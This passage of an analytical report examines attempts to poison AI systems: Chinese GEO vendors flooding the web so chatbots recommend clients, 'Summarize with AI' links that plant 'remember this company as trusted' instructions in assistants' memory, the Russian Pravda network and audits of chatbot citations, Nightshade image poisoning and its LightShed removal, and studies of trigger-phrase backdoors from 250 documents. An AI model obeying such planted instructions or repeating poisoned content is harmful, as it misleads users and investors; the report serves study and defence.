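A man named Li, whose company operates Liqing, was blunter. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, quotes him as saying: "We in the GEO industry are basically poisoning [AI]." According to China Media Project, he added that every business loves the practice and hopes others won't use it. Li also told CCTV that a company unable to get its own product recommended could at least pay to smear a rival's product. He said that dozens of phone models compete for five or at most ten places in a chatbot's answer, and that a brand with an advertising budget of over 100 million yuan could spend a few million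 on poisoning.

Wang and Li had an obvious reason to exaggerate their abilities, so reports about particular clients are more informative. The Star, citing Chinese media, reports on a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package. The vendor used AI to write articles and posted them from thousands of accounts. During those six months, several AI assistants put the company at the top of their lists of recommended brands. Beijing Youth Daily describes an obscure liquor brand that used small websites to claim a higher overall score than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous brands. Several chatbots then included it among the country's top ten.

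The liquor case is the closest of these to a confirmed real-world attack, because a real seller made an unfounded claim and chatbots acted on it. But the newspaper named neither the brand nor the chatbots, and no chatbot company has confirmed the story. Germain told Pierre-Louis about a case he had found outside China, in which AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had posted.

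The service is cheap compared with conventional advertising. Lv reported in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one vendor charged 3,600 yuan, about 520 dollars, per keyword per quarter and promised that the client would appear in several chatbots' recommendations within seven working days. A marketing specialist told Beijing Youth Daily that the most eager buyers include small and new brands that can't afford to advertise on large platforms, and makers of health products and cosmetics, which have high profit margins. The vendor asks the chatbots the same questions before and after the campaign, and the job counts as done once the brand appears.

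Estimates of the trade's size differ by a factor of about 140, which is too much for them to be useful. Lv cites a market research firm that valued China's GEO industry at 34.9 billion yuan in 2025, while Jungco gives a figure of about 250 million. The trade survived the broadcast. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the publicity had made more people aware of the trade, and that vendors had switched to milder descriptions of their work, such as "source management".

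The users who attacked Tay wanted its answers to be as outrageous as possible, but sellers need customers to keep trusting the chatbot. One vendor told CCTV that GEO works because people don't realise they are reading an advertisement. Sellers will therefore try to change a few valuable answers without making the chatbot look unreliable, and will keep paying as long as the sales cover the cost. The same method suits governments that want chatbots to repeat their propaganda.

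Investors also ask chatbots about companies, and a misleading answer can cost them more than a bad wristband costs a customer. In August 2026, Caixin Global reported a GEO executive's claim that listed companies now meet GEO vendors and public relations firms before publishing their earnings. The vendors find out how chatbots answer investors' likely questions, write articles that favour the client's version and post them where chatbots look for information. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80 to 90 per cent of investors who ask a chatbot about the earnings will see that version. Some clients also pay for damaging material about competitors.

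If the executive is right, companies are paying to mislead people who might lose far more than the price of a wristband. But Caixin Global's AI-generated summary of its report mentions no investor who lost money and no test of the guarantee, so the claim is better evidence of what vendors offer than of harm.

### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to plant an advertisement directly in a customer's AI assistant. Many assistants keep notes about each user, such as a preferred writing style, and consult them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to add mentions of themselves to these notes through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites.

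Such a button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a request already typed in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves this as if the user had wanted it. When the user asks for a recommendation weeks later, the saved note may bias the answer towards the company.

Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, which provides ready-made code for the buttons. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), another AI-generated record, gives the number of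 companies as over 50, apparently a mix-up with the number of requests.

These findings show that real companies tried this for their own benefit, which the tests by CCTV's insider and Germain could not show. They do not show how often it worked. Microsoft did not count the users who clicked or whose assistants stored a note. It wrote that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

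A planted page can affect anyone who asks a relevant question, whereas a planted note affects only the person who clicked. But the note remains even if the company's website is taken down, and the user has to find it in the assistant's settings and delete it.

### Where deception begins

Marketers reply that ordinary GEO is no more sinister than SEO. Yue Qi, a product executive, told Beijing Youth Daily that "white-hat" GEO avoids false information and technical loopholes and only makes good content easier for chatbots to find. This is a reasonable defence of some GEO. If a company publishes its wristband's true battery life in a clear table, chatbots can more easily give customers the correct figure.

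Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, who study competition law at Nankai University, largely agree. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), they argue that publishing accurate information isn't illegal merely because a company does it repeatedly or because chatbots then recommend its products. They say regulators should instead ask whether the content is true, whether people can recognise it as advertising and whether it misleads them. They add that a company can mislead people without saying anything clearly false, by selecting favourable facts and repeating them.

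Accurate content can still mislead when chatbots treat agreement as evidence. Even if every article about the Qingdao boilers was accurate, posting them from thousands of accounts made one company's advertising look like the opinion of thousands of people. Chen Guici (2026), in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*, found that a leading vendor stressed it published nothing false but offered to bury complaints such as "slow service" under positive articles. Microsoft's buttons might not contain false statements either, but they trick users into giving an instruction they never intended. A company therefore deceives people when it hides its own part in what a chatbot finds or remembers, as well as when it invents facts.

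Chatbot companies can make poisoning harder by giving more weight to trustworthy sites. An advertising official said in Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek now treats government websites and central media as core sources and personal publishing accounts as high-risk ones. But a vendor told the newspaper that his company also pays for articles on news websites, because chatbots give those sites more weight. Ranking sources may therefore make attacks more expensive without preventing them. It also gives power to whoever decides which sources to trust. China Media Project argues that the state media's alarm about "AI poisoning" fits the Communist Party's wider effort to control information.

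Regulators were slow to act against the GEO trade. The day after the broadcast, China's market regulator promised to investigate the abuses CCTV had exposed. *Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) lists immediate action against several companies from the show, including food producers and an e-bike firm, but none against Liqing's operator. The internet regulator later made AI data poisoning a priority in an enforcement campaign.

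In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO vendor 50,000 yuan for inventing rankings in bulk, according to IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). A vendor charging 3,600 yuan per keyword per quarter would earn about that much from 14 keywords in three months. The regulator confirmed that the vendor made false claims for commercial purposes, but not that any chatbot repeated them. As Chen and Zhu explain, a regulator can punish an invented ranking as false advertising without proving that it affected a chatbot.

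The advertising industry responded with its own rules in September, when the China Association of Commercial Advertising issued the standard that calls for 30 runs. The standard is voluntary, and companies in the trade helped write it. Search Engine Journal reports that it forbids vendors from promising "absolute control of model output", which is hard to reconcile with Wang's offer of a top-three place on any platform.

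## State propaganda aimed at chatbots

Governments and their supporters can also publish material for chatbots to find, hoping to gain political influence rather than customers. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. Hershkovitz counts it as data poisoning, although in his summary he claims only that its content "may later be scraped" into training data. Whether he is right depends on what the network's operators wanted and what chatbots did with its articles.

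### Millions of articles and few readers

VIGINUM, the French government agency that counters foreign information operations, published the first detailed account, *Portal Kombat*, in 2024. It found 193 connected sites, the oldest from 2013. The early ones carried local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the operators added sites for occupied and front-line areas. In June 2023 they launched five sites with "pravda" in their names, in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

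The sites publish only material that software copies from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites and translates automatically. One French article mistranslated the name of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "the Column". The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, but in November 2023 they averaged only about 31,000 visits each.

By early 2025 the network had expanded to Africa, Asia and North America. In *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites, including one about NATO and one about the French president. It estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year, based on what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours. The estimate is rough because three of the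 ten sites accounted for 86 per cent of the articles, and it is probably too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The American site published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, but it had only 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average.

The network's articles have spread further because other people link to them. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four fifths of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedias, and most led to crimea-news.com, one of the old local sites. Many of the editors who added them may just have wanted a source for local news.

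The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks extremism and foreign influence, found 919 websites other than Wikipedia that had linked to the Pravda network within a year (*Link by link*, 2025). It examined one page from each of the 303 that published in English. On 81 per cent of those pages, the writer treated the Pravda article as a credible source. ISD points out that search engines treat a link as a sign of trust, even if the writer was refuting the article.

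The extent of the Russian state's involvement is uncertain. DFRLab's *The Pravda Network* traces the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea whose owner has links to the Russian-backed government there. This suggests a connection to the state but does not establish who ordered or paid for the network.

### Are the articles meant for machines?

The American Sunlight Project argued that a network with so few readers might be intended for software. It called the suspected technique "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. Its researchers noted that the sites had no search function, that scrolling often failed and that nobody seemed to be trying to attract an audience. The same article appeared at many addresses, which would make a program that collects web pages more likely to pick it up.

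The researchers presented this only as a possibility. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, they wrote of a "potential intent", and their report gave two other possible motives: to saturate the web with pro-Russian material, and to make claims more believable by having people see them in several places. Others were less careful. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote that their employer NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had "confirmed" that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* states that the network "aims (and succeeds)" at polluting language models.

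The network's operators did not build their copying software for chatbots, though they may have found a new use for it later. One of the American Sunlight Project's arguments is that the network appeared in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, but only the sites with "pravda" in their names date from then. VIGINUM showed that those sites share their infrastructure and methods with older ones, including dozens that the operators set up during 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed.

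Search engines are a plausible alternative target. In October 2023 VIGINUM searched Google for "leader palestine syndicate" and found the French Pravda site at the top of the results, although the site did not rank highly for general phrases such as "France Ukraine". The English site gives web crawlers a complete list of its pages. This makes the pages easier to collect for training, but ordinary websites publish such lists to help search engines. The operators can target both search engines and chatbots, because a chatbot that searches the web will find pages that rank well.

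The operators may also want to impress whoever pays them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, notes that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. This is conjecture in Pravda's case, but it would explain the broken pages just as well as the grooming theory does. Software that copies articles can cheaply produce an impressive number of them, whether or not anyone reads them.

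The most explicit statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who lives in Russia. In January 2025 he told a meeting in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez treat the speech as foreshadowing what Pravda did, but Dougan runs a different group of fake news sites, known as CopyCop. The American Sunlight Project reports that the wider network behind Pravda has amplified CopyCop's content, although this does not mean that Dougan speaks for Pravda.

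Dougan also had a reason to exaggerate. *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, on the pseudonymous researchers' blog gnidaproject, says that his speech sounded almost like a business pitch and that he complained about his small budget. He cited NewsGuard's earlier findings about chatbots as proof of his success, and NewsGuard then cited his speech as evidence of Russian strategy. In *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a discussion hosted by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) in Washington, Joseph Bodnar of ISD was more sceptical of Dougan's results, saying that to his knowledge no CopyCop site had appeared in chatbots' answers. The speech is good evidence that someone close to Russian influence work wanted to change chatbots and was looking for money to do it.

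A government that wants to weaken foreign support for Ukraine may pay for propaganda for years without knowing whether it works. It has no figure comparable to the sales that a company can check when deciding whether to keep paying for GEO. The Pravda network's small readership has evidently not discouraged its operators. By March 2026 Bodnar put the network's output at seven million articles.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

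NewsGuard published the first prominent test in March 2025. According to The Decoder, it asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about 15 false stories that the network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33.55 per cent of their answers and gave no real answer in 18.22 per cent. NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot, so it is unclear whether a few of them raised the average.

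NewsGuard also claimed that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but a test of 15 stories cannot show that. An earlier NewsGuard test, in June 2024, found that chatbots reproduced Russian disinformation 31.8 per cent of the time. If the two tests are comparable, the many articles published in between made little difference.

The Misinformation Review study reached a very different result a month later. On 22 April 2025 its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers (8 per cent), but only four of those used the link to support a falsehood. In most of the others, the chatbot warned that the claim was unverified or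 came from a disinformation campaign. But about a third of them presented Pravda as one side in a set of "conflicting reports".

The average is low, but the chatbots differed widely. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers. Almost all the links to Pravda came from Copilot, which must therefore have linked to the network in roughly three out of ten of its 104 answers.

Bodnar's team at ISD tested whether chatbots cite official Russian media such as RT and TASS. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five topics related to the war in Ukraine, in five languages. About one answer in five cited Russian state media. ChatGPT performed worst and Gemini best, though Gemini's result in the Misinformation Review study might have suggested the reverse. ISD wrote in November 2025 that the chatbots had rarely cited Pravda itself.

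At the same event, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies presented its own research, which gave a much higher figure. It found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had cited "state-aligned propaganda sources" in 52 per cent of their answers about the conflicts in Ukraine, Gaza and Taiwan. The foundation blamed Western news publishers for blocking AI companies from their sites, which leaves chatbots with fewer good sources.

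In July 2026 the British think tank Demos released a test of how five AI models respond to claims from another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in the Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the foundation poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products, and asked the models about them in English, French and German.

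Of the models' answers, 16.6 per cent endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked them. Another 30.9 per cent discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. All five models cited the organisation favourably at least once.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
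|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Repeating a false story spread by Pravda | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| The same test | Linking to a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD, 2025 | Citing Russian state media | About 20% |
| FDD, 2026 | Citing state-aligned sources on three conflicts | 52% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Endorsing a claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |

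Some of these figures measure different things. A chatbot that cites TASS for the Russian government's position has not necessarily repeated a falsehood, so the 52 per cent does not mean that half of the answers were wrong. The Misinformation Review study also says that NewsGuard counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation, and that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. These criticisms are hard to check because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its scoring rules.

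The choice of topic matters a great deal. The Misinformation Review study used three kinds of question, and each question produced 32 answers:

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers with a link to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three about well-known falsehoods that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five taken from NewsGuard's test | 160 | 14 |
| Five about details found only in Pravda's articles | 160 | 20 |

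The researchers concluded that the links resulted from data voids rather than grooming. When someone asks about an invented detail of a Ukrainian biological laboratory, Pravda may be the only site with a matching page. The researchers argued that successful grooming would have produced links in answers to all kinds of questions.

This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has changed how chatbots describe the war in general. It is a weaker argument against retrieval poisoning, because an attacker can exploit a data void on purpose. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain succeeded with his invented hot dog contest because nobody else had written about it. A propagandist who publishes thousands of articles on obscure subjects will also end up with the only page on some of them. The study concedes that people can create data voids artificially, and the chatbots' answers cannot show whether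 Pravda's operators did so. The likely harm is still limited, because a planted page matters only when a user asks a very specific question.

ISD also wrote neutral, biased and malicious versions of its questions, and the share of answers citing Russian state media rose from each version to the next. People who already believe a false story are therefore more likely than people who ask neutrally to get answers that draw on propaganda and confirm their belief.

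Language made less difference than the researchers expected. Bodnar reported no statistically significant variation among ISD's five languages. His result concerns topics that Russian state media cover widely, so it does not rule out a problem in small languages with few reliable news sites, in which the Pravda network also publishes.

A chatbot's version and its access to the web could also change the result. OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a model that the company offered only to developers and has since retired. Mistral said that Demos had used its raw model rather than its finished product, which has built-in reasoning and checks context. The 16.6 per cent figure is the most recent, but it is therefore a poor guide to the leading chatbots of 2026.

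A chatbot without web search cannot retrieve a new Pravda article and has to rely on its training. Researchers could measure the effect of search by asking one chatbot the same questions with search on and off, but none of these audits appears to have done so. The Misinformation Review researchers used the four chatbots' public websites and found no invented web addresses in the answers, which suggests that the links to Pravda came from searches.

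### Traces in trained models

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for propaganda in the models' own parameters. The researchers started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It held 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, or about one page in 50,000 of a single monthly crawl. That share is larger than the share of false pictures that Carlini and colleagues needed for their targeted attack on an image model.

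A page in the archive may not reach a model, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality text before training. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. A base model has not had the later training that makes a chatbot hold a conversation, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of a known article. If it continued with the article's own words, the article was almost certainly in its training data.

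| Material | Copies in Common Crawl | Could the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Not testable, because most articles are newer than the model's training data |
| An RT article alleging US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
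| Articles from Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because the crawler could not load the text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, of a kind that Glassbridge sites carry | Readable pages | Yes, almost word for word |

The RT article is the best evidence that state propaganda has left a trace in a model's parameters. But RT published it for human readers, and nothing suggests that RT was trying to poison a model. The test also does not show that the model would repeat the article's claim when asked a question, because a model could memorise the text and still correctly call the claim false.

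DFRLab nevertheless concluded that training data "has already been compromised", and cited Anthropic's laboratory finding about 250 malicious documents. DFRLab's own results are more mixed, since Doppelgänger had far more than 250 pages in the archive but left no trace that the researchers could find. No study appears to have shown that the Pravda network changed any model's parameters, or that memorised propaganda changed what a chatbot told its users. DFRLab could repeat its test when a large base model with newer training data becomes available.

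### Blocking known sites

Developers can deal with retrieved propaganda more easily than with memorised propaganda. Researchers have published lists of the Pravda sites, so AI companies could exclude them. Jamil Jaffer, a national security lawyer on the same panel as Bodnar, warned that some people would accuse a company that did this of rigging its model. Bodnar answered that companies could instead rank the sites lower or label them as state-affiliated, which he did not regard as censorship.

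NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes a test in which the company added its ratings of 35,000 publishers and a second dataset to existing models. The filters "completely eliminated" false answers about a set of Russian claims, whereas the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in one in five answers. But NewsGuard was testing its own data, and a filter will do best against claims and publishers its makers already know.

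A list of bad sites will also miss other copies of the same story. Pravda takes its articles from elsewhere, so the original Telegram post or news agency report remains online after a chatbot stops using Pravda. Some of the websites ISD found, including well-known publications that no company would want to block, had repeated the network's claims in their own articles.

### An accusation from China

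Claims about foreign poisoning also come from China, but with much less evidence. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, another AI-generated entry in its incident database, describes a "covert industry chain" that plants false data and backdoors in large models. It warns of threats to political security and of foreign interference.

The entry identifies no official, attacker or affected model and includes no test results. The hidden industry it describes resembles the GEO trade that CCTV exposed in March 2026, whose documented customers were Chinese companies selling boilers and liquor. Chinese authorities may have unpublished evidence of foreign attacks, but outsiders cannot tell from the entry whether it describes such attacks or domestic advertising.

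## Artists and activists who poison training data

The people behind Nightshade, a program that poisons pictures, and Poison Fountain, a campaign that supplies poisoned code, have publicly explained what they are doing and why. By contrast, it is unclear whether the Pravda network's operators wanted to influence chatbots.

Nightshade grew out of artists' anger at companies that train image generators on their pictures without permission. Artists can join opt-out lists or add do-not-collect notices to their websites, but companies can ignore both. In a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's developers complained that companies could do so "with zero consequences".

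Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a discussion at which Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, offered to help artists. He suggested, among other things, a tool that would turn their art into digital junk once a company had added it to a dataset. The artist Karla Ortiz replied that she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone typed her name into an image generator. A few months later, she and two other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and two other companies.

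### How Nightshade works

Image generators learn from captioned pictures. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) first tried a crude attack that paired pictures of cats with captions about dogs. With 1,000 such pairs in the training data, the generators produced the wrong image for the poisoned word more than 90 per cent of the time. But a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89 per cent of the false pairs.

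Nightshade hides the mismatch. It starts with a real photo of a dog and an honest caption, and alters the photo so slightly that people still see a dog. In the following formula, x is the photo, δ is the alteration, x with the subscript "cat" is a picture of a cat, and F is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_{\text{cat}})\rVert^2 \quad \text{while the visible change stays below } p$$

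The program looks for the alteration that makes the photo's numbers most similar to the cat's, within a limit p that keeps the change hard to notice. A generator that trains on enough of these photos learns to associate the word "dog" with cats. Anyone who asks for a dog may then get a cat, and because this needs no secret trigger, it is not a backdoor.

A small number of poisoned pictures can be enough because even a large dataset contains relatively few pictures for most words. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92 per cent of the nouns each appear in fewer than 240,000 captions.

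Shan and colleagues trained one generator from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new pictures each. For one of the three, Stable Diffusion XL, they also measured how far the damage spread to words with similar meanings. The table shows how often a classifier failed to recognise what they had asked for:

| Word in the request | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
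|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned word | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| The 5 or so closest words | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| The next 13 or so | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| The next 52 or so | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| About 1,900 more distant words | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no damage, since unpoisoned generators also failed up to 8 per cent of the time. The attack is harder to get round because it also affects prompts that use words with similar meanings. Otherwise a company could replace "dog" with "big puppy" in its users' requests.

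Attacks on many words at once harmed the whole generator. When the researchers poisoned 250 words with 100 pictures each, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse than a generator from 2017 on two common measures of quality. But this took 25,000 poisoned pictures in an update with only 100,000 ordinary ones.

Artists would probably need many more poisoned pictures to affect a large commercial generator trained from scratch. When the researchers tested training from scratch, the number needed for 90 per cent success stayed at about 2 per cent of the number of clean pictures related to the targeted word. They estimate that about 0.1 per cent of training pictures are associated with the word "dog", which would be 600,000 pictures in a collection the size of LAION-Aesthetic. If the 2 per cent rule held at that scale, artists would need about 12,000 poisoned dog pictures. They would also have to coordinate,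 because the attack works best when all the pictures push the generator towards the same wrong animal.

Shan and colleagues report that people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. LightShed's project website lists more than 8.8 million downloads by 2025, but that total includes Glaze, an earlier program by Shan and colleagues. Glaze is meant to stop people from adapting a generator to copy one artist's style, and they found it little better than the crude attack at corrupting a generator for everyone. Neither figure measures how many poisoned pictures artists have put online, or how many of those pictures companies have used for training.

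### A program that removes the poison

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a company could find and remove Nightshade's alterations. Nightshade has to be public for artists to use it, so a company can also run as many ordinary pictures as it likes through the program and study what changes.

LightShed learns from such examples to reconstruct the alteration while ignoring what the picture shows. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), it relies on the alterations being more regular than the pictures they are hidden in. LightShed uses its estimate of the alteration, written δ with a hat, to decide whether someone has poisoned the picture. If so, it subtracts the estimate:

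$$x_{\text{clean}} = x_{\text{poisoned}} - \hat{\delta}$$

Shan and colleagues had tested several more general filters, with much worse results:

| What the filter looks for | Nightshade pictures it caught | Clean pictures it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually large errors during training | 47% | 10% |
| Captions that do not match their pictures | 47% | 10% |
| Unusual effects on the model's parameters | Under 32% | 10% |
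| Nightshade's own pattern (LightShed) | 99.98% | 0% |

The figures come from different tests, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. At LightShed's detection rate, only two or three of the 12,000 poisoned dog images would go undetected.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that existing image models can remove such protections, so companies may not need a specially trained program.

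In a University of Cambridge press release, Foerster and colleagues described LightShed as a call for better protection for artists, and they share the code only for research. However, a company could build a similar tool from the published method and use it to take artists' work.

Nightshade's developers had expected something like this. MediaNama reported in January 2024 that they thought the program was unlikely to keep working indefinitely, because AI companies would find ways around it. Shan and colleagues also argued in their paper that if companies discarded every picture they recognised as poisoned, Nightshade would act as a "do-not-train" filter, which is what the artists wanted.

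This argument works against a filter that only detects poison, but LightShed also removes it, so a company could clean the picture and train on it anyway. Nightshade would then protect artists only by making their work more expensive to use. Its developers say they want to raise the cost of unlicensed training until buying licences becomes a realistic alternative.

Whether Nightshade raises costs enough to make companies buy licences depends on the cost of cleaning the pictures. Suppose a licence costs a dollar per picture, while checking and cleaning a picture costs a tenth of a cent. A company that wanted a million pictures would pay a million dollars for licences or 1,000 dollars for cleaning. Nightshade would hardly affect its choice, although the risk of a lawsuit might.

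### Poison Fountain

In early January 2026, a group calling its project Poison Fountain started asking website owners to help damage AI models. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the group's members work for major US AI companies. This claim comes from a project insider who spoke to The Register, and Landymore does not independently confirm it.

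The group asks site owners to hide links on their pages that lead AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to poisoned material. The insider described this material as code with logic errors and other bugs. A model trained on enough of it might write faulty code. Unlike the artists, the group openly wants to harm models. On its website, it cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and writes, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

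Landymore wrote about the project about a week after its launch, too early to tell how many site owners would take part or how easily AI companies could filter out the material. To show that the project worked, someone would need more than a count of participating sites. They would have to find the code in a company's training data after filtering and show that the resulting model wrote worse code because of it.

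The project faces a difficulty that Nightshade does not, because large models tolerate much random noise, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Public code already contains many bugs, and models still learn to program from it. The group wants an untargeted effect, like the attackers in many simulations of federated learning, and would probably need a lot of bad code to make a model noticeably worse overall.

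### Sixty dollars and 250 documents

Two research findings make such projects sound easier than this. First, Carlini and colleagues estimated the cost of poisoning image collections by buying expired domains. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or the similar COYO-700M. In LAION-400M that is about 40,000 pictures, 40 times as many as the researchers used in their simulated attack.

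However, 60 dollars might not be enough to repeat that attack, because the pictures on the cheapest domains may not have suitable captions. In the simulation, the researchers chose pictures by their captions and set a budget of 1,000 dollars.

The researchers also proposed a defence, which they say six of the datasets adopted. The maintainers publish a digital fingerprint of each picture, so that anyone who downloads the collection can reject pictures that have changed. But websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. Within a year of LAION-400M's release, about 183 million of its 408 million pictures had changed at least slightly, and a strict check would reject them all.

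The second finding concerns language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models to find out whether larger ones need more poison. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked on models of every size:

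| Parameters | Approximate training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Share of the text in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger datasets make the attack easier, because there are more places to plant those documents.

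This seems to contradict the Nightshade result, in which the amount of poison had to grow with the amount of clean data. The difference is probably that Nightshade has to override hundreds of thousands of clean pictures of dogs, while a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else in the training data has no clean examples to override.

Because of the same difference, the 250-document result is a poor guide to whether Poison Fountain will succeed. Souly and colleagues showed that a few documents can plant a backdoor, but did not show that a few can make a model worse in general.

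### From the laboratory to a commercial model

These experiments left out several steps in building a commercial model. Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, but an activist's pages would first have to pass the developers' filters, which might remove strings of gibberish. The developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could weaken the poison's effect.

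The evidence is mixed on how well further training on clean data removes the effects of poisoning. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. Shan and colleagues poisoned an image generator with 500 pictures and found the effect more persistent. After training on another 200,000 clean pictures, the generator still produced the wrong image for the poisoned word 84 per cent of the time.

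Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They describe earlier research on this as inconclusive and acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish. They poisoned a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only through the service that lets customers train their own versions, so other people's versions were unaffected.

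None of these studies reports that artists or activists have harmed a model in public use. Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, claims that in January 2025 researchers documented a related case, in which hidden instructions in code comments on GitHub poisoned a customised DeepSeek model. This account is second-hand and does not come from DeepSeek, and it does not show that protesters were responsible or that DeepSeek's own chatbot was affected. An attack by artists or activists may still have succeeded without being reported, because a company that found such damage in its model might prefer to repair it quietly.

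### Self-defence or sabotage

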